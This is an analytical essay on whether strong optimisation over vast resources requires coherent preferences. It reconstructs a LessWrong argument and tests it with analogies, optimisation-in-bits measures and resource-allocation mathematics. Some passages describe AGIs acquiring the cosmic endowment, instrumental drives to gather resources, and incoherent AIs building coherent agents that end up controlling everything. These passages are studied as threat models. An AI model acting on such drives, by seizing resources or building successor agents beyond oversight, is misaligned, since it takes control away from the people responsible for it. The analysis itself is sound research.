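# Does strong optimisation over resources require coherent preferences?

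## What does the argument claim?

Agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research close to decision theory, studies what any capable decision-maker must be like. One of its standing questions is whether such a decision-maker must have coherent preferences, meaning preferences that a single scale of better and worse could describe. According to an argument from 2022, an agent with many unused resources has reason to search hard for the best use of them. The next premise is that a search that hard requires coherent preferences. The conclusion is that the agent has reason to make its own preferences coherent, or to build something whose preferences already are.

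Suppose a retired schoolteacher has planned for a small house, a pension and a yearly trip to the coast. She then inherits a valley with four thousand hectares of forest and marsh, two villages of rented houses, a quarry, and more cash than she could ever spend. Nearly all of it does nothing for any of her aims. She cares about the marsh birds, the villagers' health and the village school, but on a teacher's salary she never had to decide how much of one she would give up for another. On Monday she would drain ten hectares of marsh to pay for a clinic, but on Friday she would close a clinic to save two hectares of marsh.

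### The terms

A *preference* ranks one option above another. For example, someone might prefer a clinic to a new quarry road. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes, such as 10 for the clinic, 6 for a restored marsh and 0 for leaving the valley as it is. Preferences are *coherent* when they are free of conflicts such as cycles, so that one utility function can represent them. If someone prefers the marsh to the clinic, the clinic to the school, and the school to the marsh, her preferences form a cycle. A utility function *u* representing them would need *u*(marsh) > *u*(clinic) > *u*(school) > *u*(marsh), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself.

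Most real choices are gambles, and evaluating a gamble requires its *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the clinic has an even chance of getting planning permission, and nothing happens without it, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Restoring the marsh is certain to succeed and is worth 6, so she should do that instead. If the marsh were worth 4, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but she should attempt the clinic. For gambles, then, the utilities have to represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

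A *resource* is something that one can spend on many different ends. Cash is the plainest example, but stone is also a resource because it can be used to build either a clinic or a school. *Optimisation* is a search among alternatives for one that ranks high by some standard, and it comes in degrees. Someone who asks three builders for plans and takes the best has optimised a little. *Strong optimisation* picks outcomes ranked far above almost all the available alternatives, as someone would by comparing a million plans and carrying out the best. *Mild optimisation* deliberately limits how strongly one optimises, for example by setting a bar beforehand and stopping at the first plan that clears it.

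The last term is *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a proxy to diverge from what it stands for once someone optimises it. A proxy is a measurable or written-down stand-in for what an agent wants. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of people who care about education and measure test scores, or care about health and count steps. A school that drills its pupils on past papers can raise their scores while teaching them less. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the general pattern as overuse of a metric. Using the metric helps to improve a system up to a point, after which pushing further on it achieves nothing or does harm. People on internet forums call this "goodharting".

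### The comment and its thread

The argument grew out of a discussion of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work, will kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On 11 July, a month after the list came out, the pseudonymous writer lsusr restated it in *The Alignment Problem* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, warning that the opinions were Yudkowsky's and that lsusr was much more hopeful.

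The argument appears in the comments on the post, which doesn't itself discuss coherent preferences. One reader said that most people stumble at the claim that the first AGI will kill everyone by default, and suggested putting more effort into explaining instrumental convergence. This is the thesis that agents with very different final aims will pursue many of the same means, such as staying in existence or gathering resources. A commenter then added coherent preferences to the list. The commenter argued that AGIs will eventually want to do something about the "cosmic endowment", which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. The most efficient way to handle so much is to optimise strongly towards a coherent goal, "without worrying about goodharting". Forming coherent preferences would therefore be useful to early AGIs, whatever their design.

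The same commenter added, more hopefully, that if AGIs develop coherent preferences only late, some ways of developing them are more likely than others, and the resulting preferences might not be arbitrary. This could affect whether humanity survives.

When challenged in the thread, the commenter only somewhat endorsed the claim that most AI systems without coherent preferences would eventually become agents that have them, whether by modifying themselves, evolving or in some other way. The commenter thought such systems would more probably build separate agents with coherent preferences to manage the resources efficiently. Those agents would then be in charge of everything, so their preferences would determine what happens. If many kinds of builders tend to make these agents in similar ways, the builders' own peculiarities may have less effect on the outcome.

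The other challenge was that an agent gets freedom from Goodhart's law and the efficiency of strong optimisation only after it has coherent preferences, so it is unclear how these benefits could explain why it would acquire them. The reply in the thread accepted that the benefits come later, but treated them as the reason to acquire coherent preferences. Such preferences "are needed to perform strong optimization", and one wants strong optimisation because of "all this stuff lying around unoptimized". Similarly, people take a driving test because they want to drive once they have a licence.

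### The steps

The reasoning has five steps. The numbering and most of the wording are a reconstruction, because the thread consists only of the scattered remarks above.

1. The agent has, or can reach, many resources that it has not optimised.
2. Using those resources well takes strong optimisation.
3. Strong optimisation requires coherent preferences.
4. So the agent has reason to formulate coherent preferences, or to build an agent that has them.
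5. The agents with coherent preferences end up managing most of the resources.

"Well" in step 2 means well by the agent's own standard. The agent needs only a rough standard to get started, and it can have one even if its preferences are disordered. The schoolteacher, for example, has not settled how many birds a clinic is worth, but she knows that leaving rent money in a drawer helps neither the birds nor the villagers. An agent must want something, though, or it would have no use for the valley. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly holds that arguments of this kind suggest some pressure towards coherence, given that the system is at least minimally goal-directed to begin with.

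The move to step 4 is ordinary reasoning from ends to means. If an agent has reason to do something, it has reason to get whatever doing it requires. Other reasons can outweigh this one, even if it is a good one. Putting one's preferences in order takes time and effort, and an agent may not do it, just as some people never write a will despite having good reason to.

Step 5 is a different kind of claim, a forecast about who will be in control. It does not follow logically from step 4, since an agent can have a reason to build a manager without building one or putting it in control. Grace (2021), writing a year before the thread, asked how coherence arguments could affect an actual AI system and named three routes: the agent has an incentive to reform itself, whatever process produces agents has an incentive to make them more coherent, or coherent agents have a competitive advantage over the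 rest. The thread's argument uses the first route and also the second, except that the maker is itself an incoherent agent. It relies less on competition, because the incoherent owners put coherent agents in charge of the resources, so those agents don't need to defeat anyone to get them.

### Two readings of "requires"

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which can be read in two ways. In the original comment, "the most efficient way" suggests one reading, and the clause about goodharting suggests the other.

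On the *efficiency reading*, inconsistent preferences waste resources. If the schoolteacher acts on her Monday view in one village and her Friday view in the other, she drains ten hectares of marsh to open a clinic and closes a clinic to save two. She ends with as many clinics as before and eight hectares less marsh. Any organisation that trades one good against another at different rates in different places risks the same kind of waste, as a hospital does when it pays far more to save a life in one ward than in the next. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* argues that a project on the scale of space exploration has to make trade-offs over a large part of the world, and that the efficient ways of making them are "parametrized" by a utility function over that part. Each efficient way of trading marsh against clinics then corresponds to a choice of numbers for marsh and clinics.

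On the *target reading*, strong optimisation is safe for someone only once her preferences are settled, because only then does the optimiser have the right goal. Suppose the schoolteacher, tired of dithering, writes down "as many patients seen as possible" and hands the valley to a manager who will search a million plans for the one that scores highest. Her instruction was a guess at what she wants, made before she had worked it out. The guess may do little damage if the manager compares only three plans, but the highest-scoring plan out of a million may leave the valley with short appointments and no birds.

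A case can present a problem on one reading and none on the other. "As many patients as possible" is a coherent goal. One number represents it and the manager will never trade in circles, so nothing is wrong on the efficiency reading. On the target reading something is seriously wrong, because the goal is a bad target for the search. In the opposite case, the manager knows exactly how many hectares of marsh a clinic is worth to her, but her two village agents each apply a rate of their own. Her preferences give the search a sound target, but the valley still loses marsh for nothing, which is a problem on the efficiency reading.

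The two readings of step 3 also require different things in step 4. She can stop the waste by using *any* consistent rate between marsh and clinics, even one she picks by tossing a coin, but to get the target right she has to find out what she wants. So proving the need for consistency doesn't prove the need for self-knowledge, and evidence for one reading should not be counted as evidence for the other.

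On the target reading, the comment also puts the AGI in the position that humans occupy in the post above it. That post, *The Alignment Problem*, gives the familiar warning that an AGI set to solve a narrow problem will sacrifice all of humanity to the solution, because that is what people told it to do. The humans specify the goal badly and the machine optimises it. In the comment, the AGI has vast resources and only a provisional idea of what it wants, and if it optimises that idea too strongly, the AGI itself ends up with the wrong future.

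### "Needed for" is weaker than "has"

This claim is easy to confuse with a stronger one in the same literature, that every sufficiently intelligent agent has coherent preferences. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay that disputes the mathematical support for the stronger claim, quotes a version that calls utility maximisers "inevitable" because any agent without a consistent utility function can be exploited. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* disputes the stronger claim on empirical grounds. It argues that humans and other animals do not show coherence of this strength, and that it is unlikely to emerge from deep learning, the method behind current AI systems.

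None of this directly challenges step 3. The schoolteacher is intelligent and has conflicting preferences, which is enough to refute the claim that all intelligent agents have coherent ones. But she is not a counterexample to step 3, because she has never optimised anything strongly. A counterexample would be an agent that keeps optimising strongly over a wide range of resources while its preferences stay in conflict. AI Impacts similarly denies that coherence arguments show that advanced AI *must* be coherent, but allows that they suggest some pressure in that direction.

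The weaker claim can still support a large conclusion. If step 5 is right, agents with more coherent preferences could come to manage most of the world's matter and energy, even if most minds stayed as muddled as the schoolteacher's.

Those agents would not have to be perfectly coherent. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out that perfect coherence in complicated problems is usually impossible to compute, because considering every possibility takes too much computation. A very capable machine might still go in circles in ways too subtle for it or human observers to detect. Step 3 also doesn't have to cover everything an agent could care about. The utility function in *A case for AI alignment being difficult* ranges only over the part of the world that the task involves. For the schoolteacher, that part is the marsh, clinics, school, houses and stone, so her views on opera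 don't have to be coherent.

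## Why would an agent with many unused resources want strong optimisation?

Searching hard for the best use of an idle valley or galaxy is worth the trouble only if that use is much better than an ordinary one and the owner cares about the difference. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument seem plausible, but they depend on both conditions. A measure of how strongly someone has optimised would help us judge whether these conditions hold.

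### Optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed such a measure, and about six weeks later he explained it more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power*. List all the outcomes that could have come about and rank them by some preference. Then count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that did come about, and divide by the total. The smaller this share, the stronger the optimisation. The negative base-2 logarithm turns the share into a number of bits:

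bits = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high ÷ all outcomes)

If there are 1,024 equally likely ways to arrange the schoolteacher's valley and she gets the best one, the share of outcomes at least as good is 1/1,024. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, she has achieved 10 bits of optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, gives the example of getting the second-best of eight outcomes, where the share is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share, so at 20 bits only about one outcome in a million is at least as good. When the outcomes are not equally likely, the share becomes the probability that something at least as good would have happened without an optimiser.

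The calculation needs a ranking, and a collection of likes and dislikes may not form one. *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that in an ordering, one can compare any two elements, and if *a* ranks below *b* and *b* below *c*, then *a* ranks below *c*. Suppose the schoolteacher's preferences run in a cycle, with marsh above clinic, clinic above school and school above marsh. Two of the three outcomes are at least as good as the marsh, namely the marsh itself and the school. For the clinic, they are the clinic and the marsh, and for the school, the school and the clinic. All three outcomes therefore score log₂(3/2), about 0.6 bits, so she would score just as well by choosing at random.

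Part of step 3 is therefore true by definition. Optimising strongly, in this sense, means landing high in some ranking, and a cycle of preferences has no top. But the ranking doesn't have to be the agent's own. If the schoolteacher's manager maximises the number of patients seen, he may score 20 bits on that ranking while her preferences remain incoherent. Natural selection and gradient descent (the procedure that trains neural networks by repeated small corrections) also move things up an ordering, and a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* said that neither needs a utility function to do it.

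An ordering of final outcomes also leaves many gambles unranked, as in the choice between the marsh and the clinic's uncertain planning permission. Yudkowsky therefore introduces a utility function when he moves from rating final outcomes to rating plans. Another commenter on the review objected that an agent can act without ranking two gambles, for instance by choosing at random. So the definition provides a ranking of final outcomes, but further argument is needed to show that the ranking must be the agent's own or must cover gambles.

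A consistent ranking is also not enough for strong optimisation. By the second law of thermodynamics, putting one part of the world in order creates disorder elsewhere, usually as waste heat. People can accept this because they care about clinics and not about where stray photons go. Yudkowsky argues that the second law would rule out optimisation altogether if preferences did not divide the world into things that matter and things that don't.

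### Rank, value and effort

A high score in bits may be worth very little to the agent, because bits depend only on how outcomes are ranked, not on how far apart their utilities are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that coming second out of three seems a bigger achievement when second place is almost as good as first than when it is barely better than third, but the score is the same. The review tries to account for these distances by measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome. However, adding a catastrophe to the list of outcomes can then lower the score, even if the catastrophe has no chance of happening.

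The score also doesn't measure how much work the search took. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. For example, suppose the valley has 1,000 fields, each with two possible uses, and no field affects any other. Choosing the better use for every field picks the single best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements and scores 1,000 bits, although it takes only 1,000 easy decisions. By this measure, anyone who owns many things and takes slight care over each of them is a very strong optimiser. Step 2 is then almost trivially true, but it gives the agent no reason to do a difficult search.

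Step 2 is stronger when good uses are rare and hard to find. If half of all possible plans for the quarry are nearly as good as the best, the schoolteacher can stop at the first one that clears a reasonable bar, which is mild optimisation. If only one plan in a million is nearly as good, a casual owner will almost certainly not find one. The argument assumes that many of the things worth doing with resources are rare and hard to find, which is plausible for anything as complicated as a civilisation.

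### The cost of leaving things idle

An agent has reason to search for better uses of its resources because of opportunity cost, the value of what it could have done with a resource and didn't. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) applies this idea to the unused energy of stars, and estimates what humanity loses by not yet having settled the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own. If the supercluster has about 10¹³ stars and ten billion people could live around each, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

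Steve Omohundro turned the economist's point about waste into a prediction about machines. Omohundro (2008), *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", including drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently. By drives he meant tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Speaking about the paper that year, he said that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. In Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, the robot seeks more computing power, a better search algorithm, and money for chess books and tutors. A system uses resources once to find and install an efficiency improvement, then benefits for as long as it lasts, so it is better to make the improvement early. Omohundro also expected systems to become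 more rational as they acquire more resources, which is close to what the commenter claimed in 2022.

His derivation does not carry over directly to the thread's argument. In the 2013 version, he starts from a rational system that maximises expected utility and infers that it will want resources. The agent in the thread already has the resources, but its preferences are disordered. The question is whether it has reason to become an expected-utility maximiser. A simpler observation does carry over, which is that using resources better gives an agent more of almost anything it might want, but this gives the agent a motive only if it wants more.

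### How much does casual use lose?

Suppose an agent has 1,000,000 units of some resource, and each unit used casually achieves only 1% of what it would in its best use. Using all of them casually then achieves as much as using 10,000 of them well. How much the agent loses depends on how it values what it achieves.

If value is *linear*, every well-used unit adds as much as the one before. The loss from casual use is 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000, and it grows in proportion to the stock. If value is *logarithmic*, each doubling of what the agent achieves adds the same amount of value. The loss is ln 1,000,000 − ln 10,000 = ln 100, or about 4.6, and it is the same for any stock because the stock's size cancels out. If value is *satiable* and 1,000 well-used units meet all the agent's wants, casual use provides ten times what it needs, so it loses nothing.

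| Units owned | Loss if value is linear | Loss if value is logarithmic | Loss if 1,000 well-used units are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 4.6 | 990 |
| 50,000 | 49,500 | 4.6 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 4.6 | 0 |

The columns use different scales of value, so numbers can only be compared within a column. In the last column, the loss shrinks as the stock grows and disappears once the agent owns 100,000 units, so this agent loses its reason to optimise as it gets richer. Whether an agent with abundant resources wants to optimise therefore depends on the shape of its preferences.

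The logarithmic agent still prefers the best use to the casual one, and if searching used no resources and carried no risk, it would search just as the linear agent would. They differ when searching is dangerous. Suppose the search finds the best use with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise ruins everything except one well-used unit. The linear agent should go ahead unless *p* is above about 99%. The logarithmic agent compares (1 − *p*) × ln 1,000,000 with ln 10,000, and should go ahead only if *p* is below one third. If it owned a trillion units, the limit would fall to one sixth, so wealth makes it more cautious. The satiable agent, with a million units, should refuse any risk. A powerful search for the wrong thing is a danger of this kind, so agents whose value is close to linear have the most reason to accept the risk from Goodhart's law.

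### Wants that run out

For many wants, satisfaction does not grow in proportion to resources. Bostrom himself observes that extra material resources help a person less and less once basic needs are met, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. An AI system whose only goal is a high mark on its current task has no use for the resources of a second star.

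Bostrom replies, in part, that advanced technology may offer new uses for resources, such as much longer lives and greater mental powers, whose benefits need not diminish so quickly. He also relies on *aggregative* moral views, which do not count one person's welfare for less because many other people are also happy. On such views, value rises in proportion to the number of good lives. He adds that it would be enough if a significant part of what is good were aggregative.

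Even a small linear part of an agent's preferences can matter a lot when resources are plentiful. Suppose 1,000 well-used units meet an agent's ordinary wants, but the agent also values every well-used unit at an extra thousandth of a point, however many there are. With a million units, casual use still meets its ordinary wants but loses it 990 points from the linear part. With a billion units, it loses 990,000 points. At a large enough scale, almost all of this agent's reason to optimise comes from the linear part, which it would hardly have noticed when it had few resources.

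An agent whose wants are satiable might also seek more resources for safety. Omohundro expects systems to protect what they have, for example by storing data redundantly and keeping copies of themselves in different places. But an agent already 99.9% certain of keeping everything it wants can gain at most a tenth of a percentage point from further safeguards, and searching hard for them may carry larger risks. The objection from satiable wants therefore defeats any claim about all agents with many resources, but not claims limited to agents with even a slight unlimited want.

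### The price of searching

Searching uses up resources too. Finding a plan by random draws takes about a thousand draws to reach 10 bits, a million to reach 20 and a billion to reach 30, because each further bit doubles the number of draws needed. Cleverer methods use far fewer resources, but even they reach a point where the next improvement isn't worth the resources it takes. Omohundro allowed for this in his talk, saying that an AI will want to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

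A large stock does help here. If the search uses 5,000 units, an agent that owns 5,000 would have nothing left. An agent that owns a million gives up half of one per cent of its stock and makes the rest a hundred times as productive. This is worthwhile on both the logarithmic curve and the linear one, since both agents prefer more to less and the units used in the search come out of the same stock. So abundance makes a search practical for an agent that already wants what the search would find.

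### Receding galaxies and the value of waiting

An agent can want the best use of its resources and still put off looking for it. One reason not to wait is that the resources may not stay available. In a LessWrong thread started by DragonGod, who doubts that strong coherence is natural for intelligent systems, a commenter replied that an AGI would still have a use for strong optimisation because there are galaxies throughout the Hubble volume to exploit "before they get out of reach".

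The galaxies are in fact moving out of reach, because the expansion of space is speeding up. Light leaving here today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, which cosmologists call the event horizon. *The Expanding Universe* (2025) explains that this horizon exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light years and counts about 20 billion galaxies inside. The Hubble volume is a smaller region, with a radius of about 14.4 billion light years, beyond which galaxies recede faster than light. A signal sent now can still reach some of the galaxies beyond it, although people often mistake it for the limit of what we can reach. So the commenter chose the wrong boundary, but this does not affect the point about delay.

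The slow rate of loss does affect the point. According to Ord, about three galaxies a year pass out of reach, roughly one part in five billion of the reachable volume. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, a hundred million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would still be within reach. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the acceleration continues, and Ord warns that they would need redoing if that model is wrong.

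On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what a civilisation does in each galaxy, by one part in five billion. Ord (2020) therefore rejects a "grand strategy of haste" in *The precipice*. Bostrom had reached a similar view, although he described the waste in much more alarming terms. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to reduce its potential drastically and permanently. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he calculates that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower such a risk by one percentage point.

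The agent's resources shrink slowly, which removes most of the urgency but helps the rest of the argument, at least on the target reading. An agent that spends a million years working out what it wants gives up one five-thousandth of the reachable universe. If its better understanding improves its use of the remainder by more than that, the delay is worthwhile. Its vast resources give it a reason to settle its preferences, and the slow loss gives it time to do so before it optimises anything strongly.

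Rivals could give an agent a reason to hurry. Omohundro expects agents to seize resources quickly to gain a first-mover advantage, and Ord's figures count only resources lost to the expansion of space, not to rivals. But an agent can take possession of resources before deciding how to use them, so competing for them need not mean rushing to optimise them. The schoolteacher can put a fence round her quarry this week and think about the stone for years.

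Some agents are also impatient by nature. If an agent values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a year's delay loses it about fifty million times as much value through impatience as through galaxies receding out of reach. But such an agent would scarcely care about distant galaxies, since even at the speed of light, getting to half of the reachable ones would take 30 billion years by Ord's estimate. If it is in a hurry, it must be to use resources much closer to it.

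## Why does trading at inconsistent rates waste resources?

The schoolteacher would lose marsh for nothing if she traded it for clinics at different rates in her two villages. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky argues, at first without using probabilities, that any agent with inconsistent rates wastes resources in this way. His example comes from a psychology experiment published in 2000, in which a hospital administrator called Robert can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, who is five, or on the hospital's other needs. Most of the subjects were angry with Robert for even considering the question.

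### One price for a life

Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100,000,000 and a list of other options, including a dialysis machine that costs $100,000 and will save 3 lives. If the hospital can buy ten machines that each do as much good, the money for Johnny's transplant would save 30 people instead of 1. If Robert cares only about how many lives he saves, he makes a mistake by his own standard when he pays for the transplant but doesn't buy the machines.

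Yudkowsky concludes that if Robert saves as many lives as his budget allows, he must act as if he puts a single dollar value on saving a life. If he funded one option at $900,000 a life and rejected another at $200,000 a life, he could move money from the first to the second and save more people. Once no such move is left, every option he has funded costs no more per life than any he has rejected, so some price, say $500,000, separates the two groups.

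The $500,000 price measures how many lives a dollar could have saved elsewhere, not what a life is worth in any deeper sense. That number of lives is the same for every dollar because Robert can spend each one on anything. If a donor gave half the budget for the children's ward alone, Robert might end up with one price in that ward and another in the rest of the hospital. He would not be wasting anything, since he could not move the money.

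The funded options also don't have to be equally good value. Robert can spend $10,000 on training nurses in hygiene and save an expected 100 lives, which is $100 a life, while the dialysis machines cost about $33,000 a life. He should fund both, because moving money from the machines to training the same nurses again would save no additional lives. To find waste, he has to compare what the next dollar would do in each place.

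### Equal returns at the margin

The general rule concerns a resource that an agent can divide as finely as it likes. Let *B* be the total amount, *xᵢ* the amount that goes to use *i*, and *vᵢ(xᵢ)* the value that this use produces. The agent wants to

maximise v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ), where x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = B.

The *marginal return* of a use, written *vᵢ′(xᵢ)*, is the extra value per unit from putting slightly more into it. Suppose the agent moves a tiny amount *ε* from use 1 to use 2. It loses about *ε* × v₁′(x₁) and gains about *ε* × v₂′(x₂). If the second marginal return is higher, the total goes up, so the original division was not the best. If the first is higher, the agent should move resources the other way. At the best division, therefore, every use that receives anything has the same marginal return:

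vᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every funded use *i*.

The number λ is roughly the value the agent would gain from one more unit of the resource. A use that receives nothing must have a marginal return of λ or less, or the agent would do better by giving it some of the resource.

Suppose the schoolteacher has 100 units of money. Spending *x* on clinics produces a value of 2√x, and spending *x* on the marsh produces √x. The marginal returns are 1/√x for clinics and 1/(2√x) for the marsh. They are equal, at about 0.112, when she spends 80 on clinics and 20 on the marsh, which produces a total value of 22.36. An even split would produce 21.21, about 5% less. With 101 units, she could reach 22.47, so the extra unit adds about 0.11, which matches the price.

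Equalising marginal returns gives the best division only when returns diminish, so that each further unit put into a use adds less than the one before. Suppose x units produce x² at each of two sites, for example because a half-built railway is nearly useless. Splitting 100 units evenly equalises marginal returns but produces a total of 5,000, while putting all 100 into one site produces 10,000.

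The derivation also adds the value of clinics to the value of marsh, which assumes that the agent already measures both on one scale. The argument as a whole needs to establish this. Robert had such a scale because all his options saved lives, but an agent with several aims may not have one.

### Prices nobody thinks about

Robert may never think of a price. He may consider it taboo to put one on life, and simply rearrange his spending until he can't see how to save anyone else. His choices may not determine a single price either. If he accepts every option below $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, and there are none in between, then, as Yudkowsky points out, his choices fit a price of $510,000 or $590,000 equally well. The efficiency reading of step 3 requires only that he act *as if* he had a price.

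Conversely, choosing by a fixed price gives an efficient result. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, recommended this as a practical method for dividing limited resources among independent activities. The planner sets a price on the resource and picks the plan with the most value left after paying for what it uses. No other plan can produce more value from the same amount of the resource or less, because such a plan would have had more left over and the planner would have picked it. The proof works for any set of options.

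But an efficient plan doesn't always correspond to a price, because many options come only in whole units. Suppose Robert has $4 million left and three options. A scanner costs $3 million and saves 10 lives, and two new wards cost $2 million each and save 6 lives each. The scanner saves more lives per dollar, but after buying it he can't afford either ward. He does better to build both wards and save 12 lives. No price per life fits this choice, because any price high enough to justify the wards, at $333,000 a life, also justifies the scanner, at $300,000 a life.

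Yudkowsky acknowledges the difficulty and limits his claim to options that are small enough compared with the budget. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) likewise notes that for many practical problems no price gives exactly the right plan, but that the method still finds good approximate plans if enough options are close to the best ones.

A large budget makes the problem smaller. Suppose no option costs more than 1% of Robert's budget, and he funds them in order of lives saved per dollar until the next one doesn't fit. He then has less than 1% of the money left, and the option he couldn't afford saves no more lives per dollar than those he funded. So his plan saves less than 1% fewer lives than the best plan. An agent with enormous resources will often be in this position, because a single clinic or power station is tiny compared with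 everything it owns. The exceptions are projects that would each use much of its resources.

### Several goods without a common scale

Robert might also care more about some lives than others. If he values a ten-year-old's life at five times a seventy-year-old's, he will give up saving eight old people to save two children. He is then no longer trying to save as many lives as possible, so that aim can't be what makes him consistent. Yudkowsky therefore turns to a case with two goods and no agreed way to add them up.

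Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and finally another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 fewer apples than she started with. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, but the second makes sense only if it is worth at most 2, and the third only if it is worth at most 3. As long as she likes apples, she is worse off however much she likes oranges.

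Alice's strategy is *dominated*, meaning that some available alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no available alternative dominates it, so Alice couldn't get more of one fruit without getting less of another. Yudkowsky claims that someone's trades are dominated whenever no set of relative values fits them. He notes that his examples are intuitive arguments, not proofs, and the claim is too strong when trades are all-or-nothing.

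Suppose Alice is offered only the first two trades and must take each one whole or not at all. If she takes both, she ends with 2 apples and 2 oranges. She could instead have had 8 apples and 1 orange, no apples and 3 oranges, or 10 apples and no oranges. Each alternative has less of one fruit, so none dominates her choice, even though she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold one for 2. If she could make half of the first trade, she would give up 4 apples for 1 orange and end with 4 apples and 2 oranges, which is 2 more apples and the same number of oranges. Her inconsistent rates cause a definite loss only when she can divide her trades.

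### Efficiency without a constant exchange rate

The same gap appears in the mathematics of choosing between several goals. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that giving each good a fixed positive weight and maximising the weighted sum always leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome. This is because an outcome with more of one good and no less of the others would have a higher sum. Fixed weights set a constant exchange rate. If a clinic bed has twice the weight of a nesting pair of bitterns, one bed is always worth two pairs. But a Pareto-efficient outcome need not maximise any weighted sum.

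Suppose the schoolteacher has three plans for her valley. The first gives her 10 pairs of bitterns and no clinic beds, the second 4 pairs and 4 beds, and the third no bitterns and 10 beds. We can write these as (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). All three are Pareto-efficient, because switching from any plan to another loses some bitterns or some beds.

If a pair of bitterns has weight *a* and a bed has weight *b*, the plans score 10*a*, 4*a* + 4*b* and 10*b*. When *a* is at least as large as *b*, the middle plan scores at most 8*a*, less than the first plan's 10*a*. When *b* is larger, it scores less than 8*b*, which is below the third plan's 10*b*. So the middle plan never scores highest, whatever the weights. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls efficient outcomes of this kind "unsupported", and the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to favour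 extreme solutions.

Yet someone who wants a balance could sensibly choose (4, 4). If her utility is the number of pairs multiplied by the number of beds, the plans score 0, 16 and 0. Her exchange rate changes with what she already has. At (4, 4) she would give up about one bed for one more pair of bitterns, but at (8, 2) only about a quarter of a bed. Her preferences are still coherent, so a changing exchange rate is not in itself a sign of incoherence.

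Every efficient outcome has a matching set of weights only if the options satisfy *convexity*. Roughly, this means that whenever two outcomes are available, so is any mixture of them, or something at least as good. In the valley, if (10, 0) and (0, 10) are available, convexity would let her have (5, 5) too, perhaps by giving half the land to each use. The middle plan, (4, 4), would then no longer be efficient, because (5, 5) beats it. With convexity, an efficient agent trades at the same marginal rate everywhere. That rate may still change when the agent becomes richer or its options change.

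Large holdings often come closer to convexity than small ones. If the schoolteacher has two such valleys and picks the balanced plan in both, she gets 8 pairs and 8 beds. She could have 10 of each by devoting one valley to bitterns and the other to beds. If she cares about the totals, balancing each valley separately wastes a fifth of both goods. With thousands of valleys, she could get very close to any mixture of the two extremes. The case for a common rate is therefore stronger for an agent with vast resources than for someone with one valley, provided that the agent cares about totals and that what happens in one place doesn't affect the others.

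### How much does inconsistency lose?

Inconsistency can waste a lot or almost nothing. Suppose two sites produce the same good, each site's output is the square root of what the agent spends there, and the budget is 100. The best split is 50/50, which produces 2√50, or 14.14. Other splits produce less:

| Split | Output | Output lost | Ratio of marginal returns | Budget that would have been enough |
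|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 14.14 | 0% | 1 | 100 |
| 60/40 | 14.07 | 0.5% | 1.22 | 99 |
| 75/25 | 13.66 | 3.4% | 1.73 | 93.3 |
| 90/10 | 12.65 | 10.6% | 3 | 80 |

The ratio in the fourth column compares what the next unit of money would achieve at the two sites, so it measures how inconsistent the split is. At 60/40, the next unit would achieve 22% more at the site with less money, but the agent loses only half a per cent of its output. Near the best split, the marginal returns are almost equal, so moving a little money hardly changes the output. For small errors, the loss grows with the square of the error, so a 55/45 split loses about 0.13%, a quarter of the loss at 60/40.

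The same degree of inconsistency can waste much more when returns don't diminish. Suppose one site always produces 1.22 units for each unit of money and the other produces 1. An agent that spends everything at the worse site loses 18% of its possible output. Robert's choice between the transplant and the machines was like this, which is why moving the money made so much difference.

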